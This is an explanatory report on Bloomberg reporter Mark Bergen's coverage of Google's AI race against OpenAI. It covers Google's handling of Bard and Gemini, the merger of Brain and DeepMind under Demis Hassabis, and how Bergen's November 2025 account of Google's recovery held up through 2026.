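# Mark Bergen's coverage of Demis Hassabis and Google's AI race against OpenAI

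## Who is Mark Bergen, and which reports on Google's AI race are his?

Mark Bergen is a senior reporter at Bloomberg News in London who has written about Google for about a decade. In November 2025, he and a colleague, Newley Purnell, published *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, which describes how Google came back in AI after three years in which analysts and technologists said it was behind. Google's main rival was OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many other Bloomberg journalists have covered the contest between the two companies, and they wrote some of the agency's best-known stories about it.

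### The companies, the people and the terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the science behind it came from Google. OpenAI's model relies on the transformer, a design Google first described in a 2017 research paper, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (2024). Google fell behind in products while its published research was helping a competitor.

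When ChatGPT appeared, Google had two large AI research groups. Google Brain, in California, had started inside the company, and Google had acquired DeepMind, in London. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This was odd to admit at the time. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes Hassabis, then 34, stalling on a San Francisco stage that August before he could bring himself to say the term. Google bought the laboratory in 2014 for £400 million, according to Turner and Bergen (2019) in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* reports that the sale followed a bidding war that also drew in Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

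Hassabis joined Google on the condition that it pledge not to let anyone use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. That pledge has since lapsed, and Google now sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to militaries such as that of the United States, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into a single unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as its chief executive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis left that job on August 5, 2026, to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, with more time for AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the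 development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and reports to Pichai. Bergen's main reports on the race all predate this change, so they describe Hassabis as chief executive.

### Bergen's career and beat

Bergen's background is in business journalism. He freelanced in Asia for publications including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, then covered telecoms, technology and media for Ad Age, an advertising trade magazine. He started reporting on Google at Recode, a Silicon Valley news site, and moved to Bloomberg in September 2016, according to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Mark Bergen*. He spent more than six years in Bloomberg's San Francisco bureau. In 2022 he published *Like, Comment, Subscribe: Inside YouTube's Chaotic Rise to World Domination*, a book on one of Google's largest businesses.

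Bergen then moved to London and largely changed subjects. A short biography from Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki, lists his beat there as venture capital, startups and technology across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Roush (2024) reported in *Bloomberg’s Bergen to write more features, investigations* that Bloomberg gave him more of both to write in October 2024, along with some editing. Bloomberg promoted him to senior reporter in January 2026. Roush (2026) wrote in *Bloomberg’s Bergen promoted to senior reporter* that he would keep the regional technology beat and also dig into AI and defense.

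Bergen worked in San Francisco for more than six years from September 2016, and by October 2024 he had been in London for more than a year, so he must have moved between the autumn of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT and Google's first answers to it came out in the same period. One of Bloomberg's most experienced Google reporters was therefore relocating around the time the story he knew best was changing.

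### The reports with his byline

Bloomberg sells its stories to other publishers, some of which list them by reporter. The fullest lists for Bergen are the American business magazine Fortune's *Mark Bergen* and two from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, NDTV's *Mark Bergen Bloomberg* and NDTV's *Mark Bergen*. Prowly's *Mark Bergen*, from a media database, adds some pieces from late 2025 but gives no dates or co-authors. The following reports on Google, DeepMind and OpenAI come from these four sources and have some bearing on the AI race. The dates are those of the republished copies, which can appear a day after Bloomberg's originals.

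| Date | What the report is about | Co-authors | Byline found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2019 | DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman goes on leave after controversy over some of his projects | Giles Turner | Turner and Bergen |
| December 3, 2019 | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, step down at Alphabet | None | Fortune |
| December 14, 2019 | Conflict inside Google grows as the company becomes less open with its staff | Ryan Gallagher | Fortune |
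| December 16, 2020 | Google workers escalate a fight over the ouster of a leading AI researcher | Josh Eidelson | Fortune |
| November 17, 2021 | Pichai expects Google's next $1 trillion to come from its oldest product | None | Fortune |
| February 2, 2022 | Pichai comments in public for the first time on Web3, a proposed internet built on blockchains | None | NDTV |
| July 12, 2022 | Pichai tells staff that Google will slow its hiring | None | Fortune |
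| January 20, 2023 | Alphabet cuts 12,000 jobs | Julia Love, Davey Alba | Fortune |
| December 27, 2023 | The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI on its articles | None | Fortune |
| January 20, 2024 | DeepMind scientists discuss leaving to form a startup in Paris | Benoit Berthelot, Lizette Chapman, Sarah McBride | NDTV |
| Late 2025 | Google's top executive in Europe asks the EU to simplify its rules on AI and technology | Not listed | Prowly |
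| November 25, 2025 | Google recovers its position in the AI race | Newley Purnell | Bergen and Purnell |
| December 21, 2025 | OpenAI's margins on sales to businesses improve, according to a report | None | Fortune |
| January 21, 2026 | Technology executives at Davos, Hassabis among them, describe AI as a geopolitical force | Amy Thomson | NDTV |

Until 2023, Bergen covered Google as a company, writing about who ran it, how it treated its employees and where Pichai thought the money would come from. AI came up mainly as a cause of trouble with the staff. Nine months before ChatGPT's release, he was quoting Pichai on a different new technology, the blockchain.

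Only two of the reports are mainly about DeepMind, and both are personnel stories. The 2019 one, written with Turner, is more informative about how Google and DeepMind got along. Suleyman ran DeepMind's "applied" division, which looked for practical uses of its research, and had built a health team of 100 people. The team's first product was Streams, an app to help doctors spot patients at risk of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's data privacy regulator said that the Royal Free Hospital in London, DeepMind's partner, had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records. In late 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would join a new Google division, Google Health, and Suleyman lost day-to-day control of the team. Google was therefore moving DeepMind's applied work into its own divisions more than four years before it merged the research groups.

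The second DeepMind story dates from Bergen's time in London and reads like startup reporting. In *Google DeepMind Scientists in Talks to Leave and Form AI Startup*, Bergen, Berthelot and colleagues (2024) reported that a team led by Laurent Sifre and Karl Tuyls was discussing a financing round that could exceed €200 million ($220 million). Their company, then called Holistic, had no product. Investors' interest in a round that large suggests that they valued DeepMind's researchers highly and that Google was finding it harder to keep them.

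None of the lists includes an interview with Hassabis or a profile of him by Bergen. The closest is the Davos report, which NDTV republished as *Tech Chiefs At Davos Highlight AI's Power As A Geopolitical Tool*. Hassabis, one of several people featured, says China's technology is just months behind that of the US, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares AI chips to nuclear weapons. Bergen also writes for Tech In Depth, Bloomberg's daily technology newsletter, but the two editions that Prowly lists are about European technology sovereignty and a NATO fund, not Google.

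Between the job cuts of January 2023 and the DeepMind story a year later, the lists contain nothing by Bergen on Google's AI products or on the merger. Fortune's only Google story by him from those months is about Google and Meta pulling out of a European technology conference. He may still have written about Google's AI work, because each list holds only what that publisher chose to run. Fortune's, for example, has neither the Davos report nor the one on the DeepMind scientists. But the gap fits his change of job. In that period Bergen wrote about smaller AI companies. He followed Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, from its attempt to raise money at a $4 billion valuation in March 2023 to its chief executive's exit a year later. He then reported on the French company Mistral and on Anthropic's arrival in Europe.

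When Bergen returned to covering Google's AI work in November 2025, he had long experience of the company and had spent several years watching its would-be challengers try to raise money. On this evidence, he had not been the reporter covering Google's AI effort week by week.

### How Bloomberg divides the work

A large news agency assigns its reporters by company, place and subject, and a company of Google's size falls under all three. One reporter covers the company, another the region where a laboratory is located, and a third the investors who want to hire its scientists. When a story crosses these lines, the reporters share it. For example, the contact details at the end of the 2019 DeepMind story list Turner in London, near the laboratory, and Bergen in San Francisco, near its owner. Four years later, Bergen was himself reporting from London.

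Others had the Google beat in California by then. Two major Bloomberg reports on the race show how much of it lies outside Bergen's work:

- April 20, 2023: Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, reported the creation of Google DeepMind. Davey Alba and Julia Love had shared the byline on the job cuts with Bergen three months earlier.
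- June 17, 2024: a long feature described DeepMind's turn from research to products, beginning with the embarrassing launch of AI Overviews, the written answers that Google puts above some search results. Bloomberg Law republished it. It appears in none of the lists of Bergen's work, and there is no good reason to credit him with it.

Readers can easily get such things wrong, because publishers who buy a Bloomberg story may write their own headline, cut the text or drop the names. The November 2025 article kept its original title, *Google, the Sleeping Giant in Global AI Race, Now ‘Fully Awake’* (2025), at Bloomberg Government, a sister service. NDTV ran it a day later as "Google's AI Awakening Sends Alphabet Near $4 Trillion, And Rivals Scrambling", which sounds like a different article about the stock market. The Los Angeles Times printed it on November 28 under a trimmed headline, *Google,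 sleeping giant in AI race, now 'fully awake'*. NDTV and the Los Angeles Times both kept Bergen's and Purnell's names, but anyone counting headlines would mistake their one article for three.

Reporters' names are left out more often than that example suggests. The trade site ITPro Today ran the Suleyman story, Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (2019), under the byline "Bloomberg News", although Turner and Bergen wrote it. Rival agencies also omit names when they retell a scoop. Reuters' *Google DeepMind scientists in talks to leave and form AI startup* (2024) credits "Bloomberg News" for the story about Sifre and Tuyls and mentions none of its four reporters. Other errors give one reporter too much credit. The Prowly database lists the November 2025 article on Bergen's page without mentioning Purnell, so someone who relied on it would think Bergen reported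 the story alone.

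## How did Google respond to ChatGPT?

A year before ChatGPT came out, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was still counting on search for growth. Alphabet had briefly passed $2 trillion in market value in November 2021, and Emily Chang of Bloomberg Television asked him where the next trillion would come from. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says the company’s next $1 trillion will come*, Bergen (2021) reported that Pichai expected people to ask computers more questions by voice and through "multimodal experiences" (those that mix text, sound and images). Adapting search to that would "continue to be the biggest opportunity". Pichai described AI as "underlying" Google's other growth businesses, which were cloud computing, YouTube and the app store, and nobody in the story talked about selling AI as a product. Four years later, Alphabet's shares added nearly $1 trillion in about six weeks.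 Bergen and Purnell, in an article republished by Fortune (2025), attributed the gain partly to Wall Street's enthusiasm for Google's AI.

### Why Google kept LaMDA to itself

Google already had a chatbot model when Pichai gave that interview. It had announced LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, earlier in 2021 and warned that the model could amplify biased, hateful or misleading text. Very few outsiders got to use it. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, describes a workshop in which Google let several authors try a writing tool derived from LaMDA. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, soon found it of little use. In 2022 Google fired an engineer who had published a conversation in which LaMDA produced false claims of human-like consciousness.

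Google's executives gave two reasons for holding the technology back, one of which was responsibility. In November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people mass-producing AI content without controls, and that it would not "be responsible for us to be the people driving that".

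Google was also cautious because of its reputation. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and so had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", CNBC reported. Pichai made the same case, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Google makes most of its money from search advertising, and people use its search engine because they expect correct answers. A chatbot that invents facts could damage that trust, whereas OpenAI had no search business to lose.

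The US Justice Department, which was suing Google over its dominance of online search, argued at trial in the autumn of 2023 that Google had been well ahead in generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) but had held it back to protect its monopoly. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) explained that the government had to show harm to consumers, and that deliberately delaying a technology would count. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search at Google, testified that it was "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity".

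Both sides in court had an obvious interest in their version. But Ghahramani had made the responsibility argument before ChatGPT existed, so Google's lawyers did not invent it for the trial. The argument is also compatible with a commercial motive. Dean's concern about "reputational risk" covers both, since Google's reputation keeps people using its search engine.

### The "code red" and the job cuts

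By December 2022 Google's leaders had declared a "code red". The best account of what this changed is Julia Love and Davey Alba's Bloomberg article, *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It reported that engineers had previously struggled to get access to Google's most advanced models. Some brainstormed with other companies' models, then looked for a way to build the same thing inside Google's bureaucracy. After the code red, leaders wanted generative AI in all of Google's most important products within months. They also decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

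Google ran several efforts at once. CNBC found that one product unit was testing a question-and-answer search page, and that one AI team had been told in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Dave and Pardes reported in WIRED that Sissie Hsiao, who ran the unit behind Google's voice assistant, gathered about 100 people from across the company to build the chatbot that became Bard.

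On January 20, 2023, while Google was rushing to respond to ChatGPT, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, more than 6% of its workforce. *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs* (Love, Alba and Bergen, 2023), the only one of Bloomberg's main stories from this period with Bergen's byline, covers the cuts mainly as a financial story. Alphabet's latest quarterly profit had fallen 27% to $13.9 billion. TCI, an investment fund, had complained in an open letter in November that Alphabet had too many employees and paid them too much, with headcount up 20% a year since 2017.

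In an email to staff, which Google posted as *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, Pichai gave much the same reason: Google had hired "for a different economic reality". But he kept returning to AI, crediting Google's "early investments in AI", promising "entirely new experiences" soon, and explaining that "being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others". Fortune (2023) concluded that Microsoft's progress in AI worried Pichai. That is plausible, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, although Pichai named neither company in the email.

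Google had been slowing its hiring since July 2022, as Bergen reported at the time. TCI sent its letter that November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of the month, so ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the cuts. AI better explains how Pichai wanted to use the savings than why Google cut the jobs. Some of the people who lost their jobs had checked AI products. The responsible AI team lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programs, according to Love and Alba.

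### Bard and the warnings from staff

Google announced Bard on Monday, February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had sent out invitations the previous Thursday. *Alternative facts?*, a scathing Search Engine Land column by Danny Goodwin, points out that the public could not try Bard, which Google was opening only to "trusted testers".

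Verdict recounted that the launch material suggested asking Bard to explain discoveries from NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, and Bard got a fact about the telescope wrong. Prakash (2023), in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*, and Goodwin both blamed the error for Alphabet's loss of about $100 billion in market value. The error was surely a large part of the cause, but investors also had another reason to sell, because Microsoft had just shown off a direct challenge to Google search.

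Google then began to distinguish Bard from search, its main product. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, told employees at a meeting in early March that "Bard is not search". Executives offered no specific uses for Bard, Elias (2023) noted in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting that Bard A.I. isn't*, a CNBC report that became an exhibit in the antitrust case. Google opened Bard to the public later that month, with a warning that it could give "inaccurate or inappropriate information", Fortune (2023) reported.

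Love and Alba's investigation, which Bloomberg published on April 19 and Insurance Journal reprinted a day later, described what had happened inside the company before that release. They interviewed 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents. Their main findings on Bard were:

- Employees who tested it called it "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy". One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.
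- In February an employee posted a note calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.
- In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, had told the group that upholds Google's AI principles that products might not need to score so highly on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. A score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch. Child safety still required 100%.
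- In March, people familiar with the matter said, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her own team had found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

Workers also said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, though some were mandatory, such as those in Google Cloud and for research in sensitive areas like biometrics.

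Google answered that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Gennai said the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with extra safeguards and disclaimers. She disputed who made the decision, but not the claim that reviewers had raised risks and Google went ahead.

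### Did Google rush Bard?

Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search at Google, testified in court in the company's defense about six months after the Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that she acknowledged "a wrong answer" at Bard's unveiling but rejected the claim of a government lawyer, David Dahlquist, that Google had hurried to beat Microsoft. She said Microsoft's own announcement had also contained several errors because the technology was so new.

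Reid was right that an error is poor evidence of haste, because chatbots still make things up after companies have tested them for months. But she did not address the timing of the February announcement. Google announced a product that the public could not use, one day before a rival's event that journalists already knew about. The government's lawyer had the stronger argument about that announcement.

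The March release is harder to judge. Google spent another six weeks on it, and senior leaders reviewed the risks. Most of Love and Alba's sources were anonymous, and some of those who spoke openly had left Google after disputes over ethics. Other employees told the reporters that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The story includes no case of a user being harmed.

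Google's own explanations make Bard's release look hurried. Raghavan testified that Google had held the technology back partly because of its factual errors, but those errors remained when Bard came out. Pichai told CBS in April 2023 that no one in the field had solved the problem of false answers, and in July the head of Google's UK business was advising people to check Bard's answers with Google search, according to Prakash. Google had lowered its standard for release within four months of ChatGPT's appearance.

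Google took risks first with a separate product that it labeled an experiment, and was more careful with search. In October 2023 its AI-written search answers, then called the Search Generative Experience, were available only to users in the US, India and Japan who had opted in. Alba and Nylen reported that several million Americans had tried them.

### Why Google merged its laboratories

The day after the Bloomberg investigation came out, Pichai announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. Training and running large language models takes an enormous amount of computing power, and even Google had a limited supply. Two laboratories would each get only part of it and duplicate much of each other's work, whereas a single team could put more computing power behind one model. Big Technology's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*, for which Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis in March 2024,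 gives this as the practical case for the merger.

The laboratories also did not get along. Former DeepMind employees told Kantrowitz that people there had felt superior and tried to keep DeepMind separate from the rest of Google. One engineer got into trouble for writing a paper with someone from Brain. DeepMind had specialized in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and people inside the lab said it had not taken text-generating models seriously enough. Hassabis partly conceded this, saying that DeepMind could have worked "harder and earlier" on engineering and building bigger models.

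Alphabet had begun to draw DeepMind closer before the merger. In February 2023 it stopped counting the laboratory among its "Other Bets", the category for long-shot investments, and moved its expenses into corporate costs. Alba and Love reported that this reflected the use of DeepMind's technology in Alphabet's other businesses. Two months later the rest of the reorganization followed:

| Who | Before April 2023 | After |
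|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Ran DeepMind | Ran the combined Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Led Google's AI and research work | Chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, with no large teams to oversee |
| James Manyika | Senior vice president of technology and society | Also head of Google Research, without Brain |

Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management. He would still report directly to Pichai and would help both research units build more capable systems. In December, Dean had told staff why Google should move conservatively. Four months later, the teams that would build its main models answered to someone else, though none of the reporting shows that his caution led to the change. Google Research kept its work on privacy, health, climate, quantum computing and responsible AI, so at least some of Google's responsible AI work stayed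 outside the merged laboratory that was building its most powerful models.

Hassabis gained Brain's researchers, the leadership of Google's main AI project and a claim on the pooled computing power. In return, DeepMind gave up much of its separation from Google's business. The urgency and the merging of the two groups caused tension, worry about resources and tighter limits on publishing research, according to Dave and Pardes. Hassabis presented the change as compatible with science. He told Kantrowitz that a reliable AI assistant for scientists would need a way to prevent false answers, which Google could then use in its chatbots.

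### Gemini and the image failure

The merged laboratory's first big product was Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023. Dave and Pardes credit it with helping put Google back in the race, and Kantrowitz wrote a few months after the launch that most experts considered it on par with OpenAI's models. In February 2024 Google renamed Bard as Gemini and announced Gemini 1.5, which could process up to a million tokens (small chunks of text or other data) at once, enough for an hour of video or about ten books.

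The same month, Google had to suspend Gemini's ability to generate images of people because it had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including some that showed Nazis as people of color. Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo that Big Technology quoted. Kantrowitz blamed organizational dysfunction for most of it. A reorganization ten months earlier was supposed to produce one focused team, but it had merged the researchers without joining them to the people who ran the products.

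Jon Victor reported in The Information that Hassabis told his staff at a meeting in early March that DeepMind was responsible for building the underlying technology, while others at Google delivered it to billions of users. Hassabis also said that teams across the company would communicate better in future. In the story, headlined "Google's Demis Hassabis Chafes Under New AI Push", Victor wrote that control was what Hassabis wanted most.

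The remarks, reported by one person who heard them, are milder than the headline. They describe a division of labor, and a manager might well say the same to cheer up a team blamed for someone else's decisions. Later that month Hassabis told Kantrowitz on the record that he was still on the research side and did not sit in product meetings. He added that he could do management, "but it's not my passion". According to both reports, Hassabis had little say over the final product, but it is less clear how much he minded. Nearly everyone Kantrowitz asked thought Hassabis's success would depend on whether Google let him push through dramatic changes to its products.

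Pichai reorganized Google again in April 2024. Google's *Building for our AI future* announced a single team for its software platforms and devices, partly to speed up decisions. Google still had another embarrassment that spring, when AI Overviews, the successor to the Search Generative Experience, suggested that people eat rocks. It had no comparable failure in 2025, and insiders told Big Technology that this was because of the tone Pichai took after the mistakes of 2024.

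## How did Bergen explain Google's recovery, and has the account held up?

Eighteen months after AI Overviews suggested that people eat rocks, Bergen and Purnell wrote that Google was no longer behind in AI. Their article came out on November 25, 2025, a week after Google released its Gemini 3 model. They attributed the recovery mainly to what Google owns.

### The argument of the November 2025 article

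Google makes the AI apps people use, the models behind them, the cloud service that runs them and the chips underneath. The industry calls this the full stack. It gives Google more control over its products and "in theory" spares it from paying suppliers, as OpenAI must. Google also has data from its search index, Android phones and YouTube, and large profits to spend on research. It had just avoided a breakup in a US monopoly case, partly because AI newcomers such as OpenAI seemed to threaten it.

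Much of the article is about chips. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) more than a decade ago to speed up search results, and for years it was effectively their only customer. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would use as many as one million of them, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The day before the article appeared, The Information reported that Meta was in talks to use TPUs too. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then fell by as much as 5.5%.

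Gemini 3 was the evidence that all these resources produced good AI. It topped LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM" (large language model). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly congratulated Google, Egypt Independent reported.

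Hassabis appears in only two paragraphs of the article. It presents putting Google's AI work under him as one of the risks the company took, mentions the failed image generator as a minor setback, and credits him with helping to keep engineers whom rivals had offered millions. It does not quote him. Its named sources are mostly market analysts, plus the head of an AI startup and the companies' own statements. Pichai's remark about the "full-stack approach" comes from a call with investors.

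Such sources are good on share prices and chip demand, but they reveal little about how the reorganization led to a better model. Hassabis gave his own explanation on a podcast five months later. He said that the merger had joined Google Brain's computing resources to DeepMind's research culture, and that the laboratory had gone back to working like a startup, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). He is not a neutral judge of his own reorganization, but he does describe a mechanism, which Bergen's article does not.

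### What the numbers can show

Bergen and Purnell cautioned that consumer interest was "harder to gauge". Some of their figures for the autumn of 2025 support much stronger conclusions than others.

| Measure | Google | Competitor | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 650 million, no period stated | ChatGPT: 800 million a week | No |
| Monthly app downloads | 73 million | ChatGPT: 93 million | Yes |
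| Quarterly cloud revenue | $15.2 billion, up 34% in a year | Amazon: more than double Google's | Roughly |

The 650 million is probably a monthly figure. Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). A monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. If Google was counting by month, Gemini had fewer than 650 million weekly users, and ChatGPT's weekly lead was larger than the 150 million difference between the two published figures.

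The download figures are a fairer comparison because the research firm Sensor Tower measured both apps the same way. Gemini had about 78 downloads for every 100 of ChatGPT's. But downloads count new installations and leave out everyone who uses a chatbot in a web browser.

Google's cloud revenue grew 34%, which implies sales of about $11.3 billion a year earlier. The article attributes this growth only partly to AI, and Google was still third in cloud behind Microsoft and Amazon. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, the analyst who called Google a "sleeping giant", also said it lagged Microsoft and Anthropic in getting businesses to adopt its AI. That caveat came near the end of the article and deserved more space, given what happened in 2026.

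### Chips and cloud computing

Bergen's account has held up best on the chip business. By May 2026 Google had deals to share its chips with Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also to get 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Google. Google's second-quarter cloud revenue in 2026 was up 82%, more than twice the growth rate that had impressed investors the previous autumn, according to Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026).

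Meryem Arik, who runs the AI startup Doubleword, had told Bergen and Purnell that TPUs mostly suited a handful of companies with very large computing bills. She also warned that anyone who built on TPUs was locked into Google's cloud service, the only place developers could get them. The customers named in 2026 are still Anthropic and Meta, so her first point still holds. Meta's reported plan to put the chips in its own data centers would weaken her warning about lock-in.

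But selling the chips has had a drawback not foreseen in the article. Google's computing resources became so valuable that its own AI researchers had to queue for them, Bloomberg reported in May. Because Google owns the full stack, it can decide who gets the chips, but its researchers cannot use the ones it rents to Anthropic.

The "flowing profits" are also under strain. According to Albergotti, Google's capital spending pushed its free cash flow (the cash left after investment) below zero for the first time since the company went public in 2004.

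### How Google lost its lead in models

Gemini 3's lead was real but short. It worried OpenAI enough that the company declared its own "code red" in late 2025, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In May 2026 Google presented a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it the following month. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing in August. Seven months after calling Google "fully awake", Bloomberg reported in June that leaders at Google and DeepMind were concerned about the company's position, as Asianet Newsable's *Did Google's AI ambitions take a hit twice in a week* recounted.

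Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan in August that Google's best released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Google was especially weak in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Coding agents had become one of the most profitable uses of AI, and companies were also using the same technology to build tools for people who do not program.

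One DeepMind engineer traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Bergen and Purnell's article, published months later, praised Gemini 3's coding and mostly judged Google's popularity by chatbot users and downloads, the measures that, by the engineer's account, had distracted Google. Shah's comment about business customers was the closest the article came to anticipating the trouble.

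Hill-Smith also made an argument that supports the article. He said OpenAI and Anthropic depend on having the best models, while Google could do very well without them because it owns so much else. Google's cloud business grew during its worst months for models, which suggests that he is right, at least for a while.

### Does DeepMind work "almost squarely" on keeping pace?

Bergen and Purnell wrote that DeepMind's earlier research, such as its work on protein folding, had won a Nobel prize but "contributed little to Google's bottom line". They said that since the reorganization, the unit had focused "almost squarely" on foundation models that keep pace with OpenAI, Microsoft and others.

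Former employees had described such a change two years before. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said morale was low among people doing long-range research, who felt that the work Google had hired them for was no longer the priority. Jayakumar thought the change was right. A research scientist told Smith that he had left partly because he doubted his project would survive. Sixteen former DeepMind employees had started companies in the previous twelve months, up from seven the year before.

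The January 2024 story by Bergen and colleagues about Laurent Sifre and Karl Tuyls is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the two men's startup was considering building a new AI model. People who leave DeepMind to do that are not trying to get away from foundation models. Some researchers did leave because DeepMind had become too commercial, but others left because it was too slow at the commercial work. Arthur Mensch, who left to co-found the French AI company Mistral, told Smith's publication, Sifted, that DeepMind was "not innovative enough", and his company released a language model within three months.

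Better evidence comes from what DeepMind did with the scientists who stayed. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the original AlphaFold2 paper, which described its protein-folding system, over the preceding year. Some went to projects related to Gemini. Others stayed in science, moving to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. DeepMind had also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) includes both findings, but draws mainly on an analysis of 20,900 technical staff at ten companies by Zeki Data, a British firm.

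Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science, so the laboratory does not appear to have been giving up science. Zeki also found a "net loss" in language models and multimodal systems, which made up 19.2% of leavers' specialties but only 15.6% of joiners'. This was a loss in share, not necessarily in headcount, because DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026. If that ratio held all year, about 31 specialists in these models joined for every 19 who left, so the group still grew.

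DeepMind has also kept publishing large scientific projects. In September 2026 it released predictions of the effect of each of the 9 billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome, Fortune reported. Two weeks after Bergen and Purnell's article, DeepMind agreed to a partnership with the British government on science and clean energy, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind* page.

Isomorphic Labs is a less convincing counterexample because it is a separate company. Hassabis said in April 2026 that he ran it as a "second workday" starting around 10 p.m. He spent the first at Google DeepMind. "Almost squarely" fairly describes the laboratory's main priority but is too strong for its work as a whole.

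### The departures of 2026

Bergen and Purnell's claim about keeping key engineers has held up worst. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver, who played a central part in DeepMind's game-playing systems, had left to found a startup in London. The startup raised $1.1 billion in its first round. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper.

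Jeff Dean left in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research. Nolan reported that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* that Google's head of data center design had also left for Anthropic by October.

Zeki's data suggest that these were part of a trend that began well before the November article:

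- DeepMind hired about 12 technical staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.
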